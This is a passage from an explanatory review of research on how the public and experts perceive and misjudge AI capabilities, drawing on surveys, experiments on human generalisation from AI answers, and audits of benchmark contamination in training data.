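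People also don't seem to hold the belief very strictly. In the Searchlight poll, 66% chose either the database or the script, and 51% knew that AI makes things up. If everyone answered both questions, at least 17% gave both answers, although a system that looked up exact answers in a database would not make them up.

### The same questions put to researchers and the public

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. One question asked which of thirteen tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Having subjective experience meant perceiving and feeling from its own point of view. For developing a new scientific theory that significantly advances a field, 25% of researchers and 31% of US adults thought subjective experience was necessary.

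These figures show how many respondents think that producing a scientific theory requires subjective experience, not how many think AI cannot do science. A respondent could think that experience is unnecessary and still doubt that AI will ever produce a theory. Another could think that it is necessary and expect AI to have it by 2100, which the median respondent in both groups considered more likely than not. The median researcher saw a 1% chance that any AI system in 2024 had subjective experience, and the median member of the public saw a 5% chance. Most people who thought a scientific theory required experience would therefore have to conclude that AI could not yet produce one.

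The gap between the groups was smallest for scientific theories. It was largest for acting as a fair judge, where 33% of researchers and 61% of the public thought experience was necessary. Answers also depended on how a task was described. Only 26% of the public thought an AI needed experience to write a bestselling novel, but 56% thought it needed experience to write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition. The researchers may not be typical of their field, since only about 6% of those who received the invitation took part.

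The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Some people may have answered 50% because they had no idea. To check for careless answers, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and found that neither group systematically expected more progress.

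However, experts and the public gave much the same median forecasts when asked about unsolved problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The experts' median forecasts, made in August and September 2025, were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

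These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a literal belief that AI looks up its answers, since no database can contain the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. The comparison is loose because the two surveys questioned different people and the forecasts were about future systems. Still, it is a reason not to infer what people expect of AI from how they say it works.

The experts disagreed with one another far more than with the public. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Some doubters argued that "pattern matching" could not extend to the creativity required. One specialist conceded that AI could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. The cycle double cover proof has since made that description outdated.

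LEAP's experts included 97 research staff at policy think tanks, whose forecasts resembled those of the other experts. The think tank staff may advise legislators and civil servants, but their answers are not evidence of what those officials believe.

LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to a newer set of questions, given in April and May 2026. One question was when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, said 2028.

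All three groups gave nearly the same forecast for the end of 2026, tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's medians imply that the length would double in about eight months and then take more than ten years to rise from three hours to eight. Few people would defend that forecast if they saw it written out, and it probably reflects separate guesses more than a considered view of what limits AI. The short-term forecasts soon looked low, because before the survey closed, METR, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

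Questions about jobs are less useful for this purpose, because the answers combine judgements about what AI can do with judgements about wages, law and whom people want to be treated by. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and also questioned AI experts (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Of the experts, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) separates some of these judgements. Academic AI experts and members of the public were asked how likely each of 71 scenarios was and, separately, how risky, beneficial and desirable it would be.

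### "Just autocomplete" and "just memorises"

The doubters on the LEAP panel show that specialists, too, reason from short descriptions of how AI works. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026), a psychologist at Yonsei University, calls such descriptions folk theories, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to deal with it. Lin applies the term to researchers and policymakers as well as lay people, since one person can hold both a technical account and an informal one. Several of these theories began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale, data sources and social harms of language models before people used it as a complete account of what the models are.

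The claim that a language model is just autocomplete is right about the first stage of training, in which developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). But this training objective doesn't describe everything the finished product can do. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on human preferences, which changes its predictions. They may also connect it to other software. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. Because it could look up information, GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

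A simpler objection to calling a model "autocomplete" applies even when the model has no tools. The term describes the task of predicting the next word, but not how the model does it. To correctly predict the number at the end of a word problem with unfamiliar quantities, a model has to arrive at the right number somehow, and testing is needed to find out whether it can.

Lin finds traces of the autocomplete theory in academic publishers' rules for authors. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this warning treats fluent language as the opposite of sound science and overlooks systems that search the literature and check their claims. The criticism is a little harsh, because the warning is true and useful to authors. But the warning doesn't help an editor decide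 how far to trust a particular system. Lin's suggested replacement does, because it focuses on which tools produced the text and how someone checked it against primary sources.

The claim that models just memorise is closer to the database answer in the Searchlight poll, and cruder than Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, which allows for new output. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially famous or formulaic ones, but it is wrong to infer from this that any given output is a copy. Lin writes that most outputs recombine patterns from many sources.

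Lin's example of this error comes from the publisher SAGE, which warns in its policy that models could "reproduce significant text chunks" without citing the source. This can happen, but Lin thinks the emphasis on it draws attention away from more common failures, such as paraphrasing a source or borrowing its line of argument without credit. An author could run a draft through a plagiarism checker, find no matching text and still submit someone else's argument.

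People who believe the memorisation theory make a different error when they judge a model's ability to solve new problems. They can explain any correct answer by supposing it was in the training data, so no success would change their minds. Lin would have them ask whether the output is a copy or near-copy of something in the training set. This is the right question, but outsiders can seldom answer it.

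SAGE and the APS also state that generative AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Of Lin's examples, this comes closest to a claim that models cannot handle anything new. Lin objects that the statement treats creativity as all or nothing, and argues that people writing a policy should name the tasks they mean and ask how reliably a system does them.

Lin's article is a perspective piece, not a survey, and its evidence is uneven. For lay people, it cites user studies and focus groups by other researchers. For policymakers, it relies mostly on publishers and psychology associations, which regulate authors rather than AI companies, and on a study of UNESCO's guidance. A committee can also adopt cautious wording without any member believing the theory behind it. Lin even praises one government document, a 2024 profile from the US National Institute of Standards and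 Technology, for distinguishing between a model and the system built on it. Officials plausibly share these folk theories, but Lin does not establish how many do.

### How far stated beliefs predict behaviour

The 45% in the Searchlight poll is the share of people who chose one phrase from a list of four, and a different list could produce a different result. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a similar question, used to check whether participants had understood an explanation of language models. The options were predicting the next most likely word, copying text the model has been exposed to, using search engines, and following a complex set of strict rules.

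Someone who believes a model uses a database would have to choose here between copying and searching. A system that searches can find yesterday's news, but copying limits it to its training text. Neither list includes "working out the answer", which many people might have chosen. None of the questions covered what people would count as a new problem, so the results don't confirm or refute the idea that the public has a new kind of task in mind.

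What people believe about how AI works also seems to have little to do with whether they use it, since regular users chose the database about as often as everyone else. How much people rely on a system can change while its mechanism stays the same. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes an experiment in which participants estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, and less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor.

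Professionals are no exception. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher. In a later trial on the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. These doctors scored between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources.

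## Experiments on how people judge an AI from a few results

Most people judge a chatbot by a few of its answers. For example, someone who has seen one solve Maya's pencil problem may have to decide whether to trust it with a tax return. To study these judgements, researchers show participants how an AI did on one question, ask them to predict how it will do on another, and check whether they expected too much or too little.

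### When users choose the questions

Vafa and colleagues use two formulas to show how a model's accuracy depends on what people ask it. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the probability that question x comes up. The model's performance on a fixed distribution of questions is

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions. On a benchmark, p(x) is the same for every model. In everyday use, people tend to give a model the questions they think it can answer. The probability of a question then depends on the model, and performance becomes

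Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

An improved model can answer more questions correctly, but it may also impress people so much that they start asking it questions it can't answer.

Two hypothetical models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. On any given question, the second model does at least as well as the first. If a user realises that the first model can only do arithmetic and asks it nothing else, all its answers are right. If the same user sees the second model solve multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus questions, only two-thirds of its answers are right.

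That doesn't always make the second model a worse choice. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers, while the second gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The user is worse off with the second model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Such harm is likely in medicine and less likely when someone wants ideas for a birthday party.

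Vafa and colleagues also prove that some choice of questions produces such a reversal for any two models, provided one can answer everything the other can and neither is always right or always wrong. For instance, a user could ask the weaker model only questions it can answer and the stronger one only questions it can't. Few people would choose questions that way, so finding out how much the effect matters requires experiments.

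### What people infer from one answer

The human generalisation function describes how a person revises their belief about an AI's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. To measure it, Vafa and colleagues took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from law to mathematics, supplied 57 of the tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set chosen to be difficult for language models, supplied the other 22. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements.

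For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. BERT also predicted the judgements fairly well. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it would rate the first as more likely to change them about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that considered only whether the first answer was right.

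Errors influenced people more than successes did. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, people were unlikely to change their view of a model's ability in chemistry if it answered a basic question about colour correctly, but more likely to if it answered wrongly.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether eight models performed as people would expect. For each question, let y be 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let b be the estimated belief that it would be right. The score for one question is

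yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where a larger α puts more weight on errors. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) confident in the answer, so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%.

At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest, 0.466. At 99%, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences.

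This is weaker evidence than the reversed ranking suggests. The gap at 99% is only 0.013, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. The score also doesn't reward a model for making fewer errors, because Vafa and colleagues divide it by the highest value the model could have reached. At the 99% threshold, it mostly measures how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. If one model fails on 20 questions in 100 and another on 60, a user who is equally confident in both will still get far more errors from the second.

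The individual failures are more convincing. For example, participants who saw a model correctly track football players swapping positions became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem. Llama-2 70B, one of the eight models, solved the first problem but failed the second.

### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that a reason for such mistakes is human projection, their term for assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. The assumption works well for judging people, because someone who can solve a hard maths problem can usually solve an easy one. Failing an easy problem is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

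In their first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%, but its success on a problem had no detectable relation to the problem's difficulty for people. Then 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's answers, and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person.

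Participants expected both people and ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. For every extra ten percentage points of people who failed a problem, predictions fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem. The smaller drop for ChatGPT suggests that they didn't think of it as a person, but they still expected it to do worse on problems that are harder for people, and its answers didn't follow that pattern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has similarly found that the difficulty labels question writers assign only weakly predict which questions models get wrong.

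The second experiment tested whether people correct this mistake with practice. People had a success rate of 78% on an easy set of problems and 23% on a hard set, while the AI's was 66% on both. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Finally, they chose who would answer ten problems from each set. The best choice was a person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

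For 59 participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers like a chatbot, and was described in the active voice. The other 58 dealt with a neutral "black box". In the first group, 34% gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% in the second. The groups were small, so this is a difference of about 20 people against 9. Fewer people in the first group made the best choice (55% against 73%). Using the AI for everything was a fairly small mistake, since it gives an average of 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

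Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted this kind of mistake with a mathematical model. People who believe in a single scale of ability expect an AI that beats people on one kind of task to beat them on the other too. While they keep this belief, they will never settle on using the AI for only one of the two. More than half of the participants did settle on using it for only one, even with the human-like AI, so experience can overcome projection when feedback is immediate and the two kinds of task have clear labels.

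The third experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might learn where in the car to install it, or get a recommendation for baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real errors that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed the more reasonable errors to one group of about 450 current or expecting parents, and the less reasonable ones to another group of about the same size.

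Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3% respectively, about 6 and 15 people, went on to use it. Since most of Dewey's answers are very useful, the people who saw unreasonable errors were wrong to trust it less. But their reasoning wasn't necessarily foolish, because they didn't know how good Dewey was, and strange errors might well be more common in bad chatbots than in good ones. The experiment involved only one chatbot, so it can't rule this out.

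Human projection can make people trust an AI too much or too little, depending on what they see it do first. Someone who sees it solve a problem that most people find hard infers high ability and may rely on it for easy tasks that it does badly. Someone who sees it make a mistake that no adult would make infers low ability and may not use it for hard tasks that it does very well. In a further model by Dreyfuss and Raux, the technology improves over time, and people who project adopt it too late and then use it for too many tasks.

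Overestimating an AI may do more harm than underestimating it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among AI-assisted projects. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI can then lower total output. A worker who underestimates the AI still gains from a better one, but more slowly. Qi and Wang did not measure how often real workers end up in the harmful range.

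### Plausible and implausible errors

A railway safety study found that people judge an AI partly by how excusable its errors seem. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked 33 participants to rate a simulated system whose only task was to highlight every person near the tracks. Müller placed the highlights by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated perfect detection 95 on average. The average fell to 66 when the system missed people who were relatively hard to see, and to 54 when it missed people in plain view.

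How dangerous the situation was had an even larger effect. When the detector missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks just in front of the train, the average rating was 36, compared with 82 when the missed person was far away and off the tracks. An instruction video had told participants that the detector couldn't assess danger. Danger is relevant to deciding whether a train is safe to run, but a safety auditor who lets it influence a rating of the detector may blame the detector for not doing a task that belongs to another part of the train's software.

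In a more recent experiment, errors on easy tasks did not clearly reduce people's reliance on an AI more than errors on hard tasks, contrary to expectation. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 when they were on the most complex, a difference that could be due to chance.

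The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five cents or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A questionnaire showed some sign of one, as participants who had seen easy errors lowered their general expectations of AI by more.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an AI that is unlike them if they can see where it fails. People rely without hesitation on calculators, which are far better than any person at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. This could explain why the results differ from those for the parenting chatbot. Someone who sees a tool fail on the simplest diagrams and succeed on the rest can learn the pattern. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food can't tell which question the chatbot will get wrong next.

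### Expecting an AI to share one's preferences

People also use their own choices as a guide to an AI's when a question has no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) studied how people judge alignment, meaning how closely an AI's choices match what people want. Participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice.

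Individuals also expected the AI to choose much as they had chosen themselves. He and colleagues combine the two tendencies in one formula. If a is a person's own choice, m the average human choice, and b the amount by which the AI's choice differs from that average, the person expects the AI to choose

ρa + (1 − ρ)m + rb.

Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose an investor would put $80 out of $100 into a risky fund, and the average person would put in $50. The AI puts in $20, which is $30 less than the average person, so b is −30. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the investor expects the AI to put in $47. An investor who delegates the decision on that basis will take far less risk than intended.

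Participants with more experience of generative AI made no better predictions. When participants predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's, they projected their own preferences to a similar degree, but their predictions were much more accurate because their own choices were more like other people's than the AI's.

### Expecting good performance across the board

If people think of an AI as having one level of ability, they should expect it to be about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this with 203 American crowdworkers, who answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two-thirds then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate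 on each topic as the human partners.

Participants without feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced the difference, but after all 16 sets, participants still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a standard method for analysing exams, to test whether participants thought a partner had one ability or several. In its models, the expected number of right answers depends on ability minus difficulty. The model fitted participants' estimates of a partner's scores better when ability could vary by topic, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected much stronger correlations among an AI's abilities than among a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round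 of feedback from weak AI partners, for example, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including two on which they had already been too pessimistic.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people's opinion of an AI after one task affects their opinion of it at the start of the next, even when the tasks are very different. In the experiment, 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at detecting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. A participant whose opinion of the assistant was 10 points higher than another's at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants' beliefs changed by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, requires.

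Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational. The participants knew that the same assistant would do all three tasks, so its record on one was reasonable, though weak, evidence of how it would do on the next.

People's experience with one AI can affect their opinions of others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, report 13 studies with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in government, for example to allocate benefits. People generalised more broadly from an AI's failure than from a human's. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) studied harmful conduct rather than mistakes. In its first experiment, an AI's behaviour affected opinions of other AIs about as much as a human's behaviour affected opinions of other humans. In its second, with 684 participants, the agent had a name, and its conduct still lowered opinions of other AIs but not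 of other humans. Biswas and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Someone who has only used an old, free chatbot may therefore expect too little of the newest models.

### Whether an AI's abilities really are correlated

These expectations may not be a mistake, because AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor, a kind of weighted average of the scores, accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

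The equivalent figure for people is typically 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). So on standard benchmarks, Kelly's participants were arguably right to expect stronger correlations in AIs than in people. The correlations are stronger partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. A group of ten-year-olds and adults would also show strong correlations between most abilities, because the adults would be better at most of them.

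A single factor doesn't fully explain benchmark scores either. Zhu found that three factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark somewhat better than one did, at least with the statistical methods that worked best. Krakauer reports that the main factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after models that reason at length appeared in late 2024. That comparison covers only eight models from before the change and four from after, which Krakauer calls too few for firm conclusions.

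Scores on two benchmarks can be correlated even if every model does much better on one than the other. For example, if three models score 30%, 40% and 50% on arithmetic and, in the same order, 60%, 70% and 80% on law, the correlation is perfect, but every model scores 30 points lower on arithmetic. Such correlations can help someone predict which of two models will do better on a new task, but not whether either will do it well. They are also calculated from averages over many questions, while most users see only a handful of answers.

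### The jagged frontier

Researchers use "jagged frontier" for an AI's tendency to do well on some tasks and badly on others that seem similar or easier. The term comes from a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants access to GPT-4. GPT-4 helped the consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on another that seemed similar.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes this with a mathematical model in which tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. In a gap of length L, at a distance u from one end, the expected squared error is

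u(L − u)/L.

It is zero at the known points and reaches L/4 in the middle of the gap, so longer gaps contain larger errors.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose planks, which stand for the gaps between known points, sag more the longer they are. Suppose half the planks are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average plank is 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long planks, so the average length underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered at random, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is on average twice as long as the average gap. Users may therefore meet more errors than a benchmark suggests, but only if the benchmark gives short and long gaps equal weight. A benchmark whose questions come from the same distribution as users' questions gives the right average.

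In this model, making the AI larger adds known points. With twice as many supports, the spans halve to 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80% of the walk on the long ones. The bridge is as uneven as before, relative to its average span, but much safer. Someone who insists that the span underfoot average less than 6 metres would refuse to cross the first bridge but would cross the second, where the average is 3.4 metres. Similarly, an AI can remain jagged even when its weak spots no longer matter for a particular use.

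Some evidence suggests that recent models are still unreliable in places. A forum post, *the 99th percentile illusion in ai*, describes a February 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues of 14 leading models. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but barely more consistent when they repeated a task. But individual weaknesses can disappear quickly, as the one on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games did between July and September 2026. A user who had learned where the older model failed would have had to learn this again for the newer one.

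### Experts

Professionals, including the highly trained consultants in Dell'Acqua's study, also misjudge what AI can do for them. In a 2025 METR trial cited by Qi and Wang, experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. These results are about whether people can tell when AI helps with their own work, which is harder than judging whether a single answer is right.

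None of these experiments tested AI researchers, who might do better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. Some social scientists use language models as substitutes for human participants. The paper argues that when a model's answers resemble people's in one situation, these researchers may expect the resemblance to extend to related situations, as it would with people. It doesn't measure how many make this mistake.

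### Old models and lasting habits

The finding that human difficulty doesn't predict an AI's success at school maths depends on a very old model, which Dreyfuss and Raux's preregistration, *Human learning about AI performance*, identifies as the August 3 version of GPT-3.5. Current models would probably solve nearly all of the 414 problems. If so, people would do best to use AI for both the easy and the hard problems, and the choices that the delegation experiment counted as over-adoption would be correct. People who expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for such a model would mainly underestimate it on those problems. Vafa and colleagues' ranking of GPT-4 against smaller models and the accuracy of the trivia models in Kelly and colleagues' experiment are also out of date.

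The ways people revise their beliefs are more likely to last. Biswas, Müller and Anthis and their colleagues decided in advance which errors participants would see, so their results don't depend on how good any real model was. But Kelly and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2023, when few participants can have had much experience with chatbots, and Vafa and colleagues expect that the human generalisation function may change as people get to know the technology better.

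Projection will cause errors as long as AIs and people generalise differently, and in some respects they still do. In experiments reported in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who learned a new verb in active sentences readily used it in passive ones, even without evidence of its meaning. Language models consistently did worse on the passive sentences.

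He and colleagues expect newer models to make choices closer to the ones people predict, which would reduce one of the two errors they found. They think the other will persist because it doesn't depend on the quality of the model. For example, if a cautious investor and a bold one each expect the same AI to share their taste for risk, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the AI chooses.

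## Audits of whether test questions were in the training data

A benchmark covers far more questions than a user would try, but its score can mislead if the model met some of them in training. Suppose 20% of a test's questions are contaminated and a model answers 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the clean ones. Its reported score is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%,

which is seven points more than it would get on equally hard questions it had never met. In general, if c is the contaminated share, m the accuracy on contaminated questions and a the accuracy on clean ones, contamination adds c(m − a) to the score. A stronger model that gets 90% of the clean questions right gains only one point from the same leak, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 24.

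Someone who sees only the 67% score can't tell this model from an uncontaminated one with the same score. Even an auditor who knows that 20% of the questions leaked can only place the clean accuracy between about 59%, if the model got every leaked question right, and 67%, if the leak didn't help.

### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the remedies that fail against it.

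| Type | Example | Remedy it defeats | Remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A web crawl collects the test's questions and answers | Filters for exact copies, if someone has reworded the questions | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The makers of a private genetics test base it on published case reports, which are in the training data | Keeping the test private | Checking where questions come from, or asking questions that combine several sources |
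| Temporal | A test asks which gene causes a disease, as if this were still unknown, but the training data include the discovery | Checking the source documents, which are older than the discovery | Asking only about matters still unresolved at the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the training data |
| Distributional | A newly written word problem follows a template that is very common in the training data | Writing new questions after the cutoff | Altering the questions in ways that don't affect the ability being tested |
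| Acquired | The model obtains answers during the test | All of the above | Isolating the model and reviewing records of the test |

The first four types of contamination involve training. They differ in whether the leaked information is about the question itself, the documents behind it, the event that settled its answer, or only the general pattern. Keeping a test private prevents direct contamination but not the other types.

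Acquired contamination does happen, and it depends on the particular test run, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out for later users. For the other types, the usual obstacle is that outsiders can't inspect the training data. This is why "unknown" is a valid answer on the disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose. They tried out the form's categories on 41 published documents.

### Searching the training data

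Auditors who have the training data can look for the test questions in it. The simplest way is to split each question into overlapping runs of words and search for exact matches. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. Maya's problem ("Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 8 to her brother. How many does she have left?") has 19 words, so it contains seven such runs, all of which include "brother". A copy that said "sister" instead would not match any of them. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on reworded test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4.

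Most models' training data are secret, so some auditors search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 questions from MMLU. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, though a question's presence on the web doesn't show that any developer trained on it. They also estimated that contamination added four points to MMLU scores, but they didn't measure this effect directly. They calculated it by multiplying the average accuracy by the contaminated share and a fixed factor of 0.4.

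In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training data for semantic duplicates, which are examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. One test item was to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that does this with different code.

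The study used Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. The researchers searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger first-stage data. They used a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test item, they took up to 100 candidates from each of five data sets, all among the 0.1% of training examples with the most similar embeddings. They then used a language model to check whether each candidate was a duplicate, because similar texts can pose different problems. Even among the most similar pairs, between 15% and 40% were not duplicates.

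The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for 100% of those in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The filters that developers use to clean training data would have caught few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP, and all the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

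Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo's last training stage. Olmo's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The developers have since corrected the error. The researchers warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because outsiders cannot run the same search on models whose training data is secret.

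The researchers consider their figures for semantic duplicates to be lower bounds, because they searched only a sample and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates when checked against examples labelled by people. A second model re-examined the accepted pairs, but even with a remaining error rate of 1%, a set of 100 non-duplicates would produce at least one false duplicate about 63% of the time. The MBPP figure is fairly safe from such errors, because the single closest match was already a duplicate for about 90% of items. This was true of only 28% of CodeForces items, so the CodeForces figure of 76% depends much more on the judge's accuracy.

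### Measuring how predictable a text is

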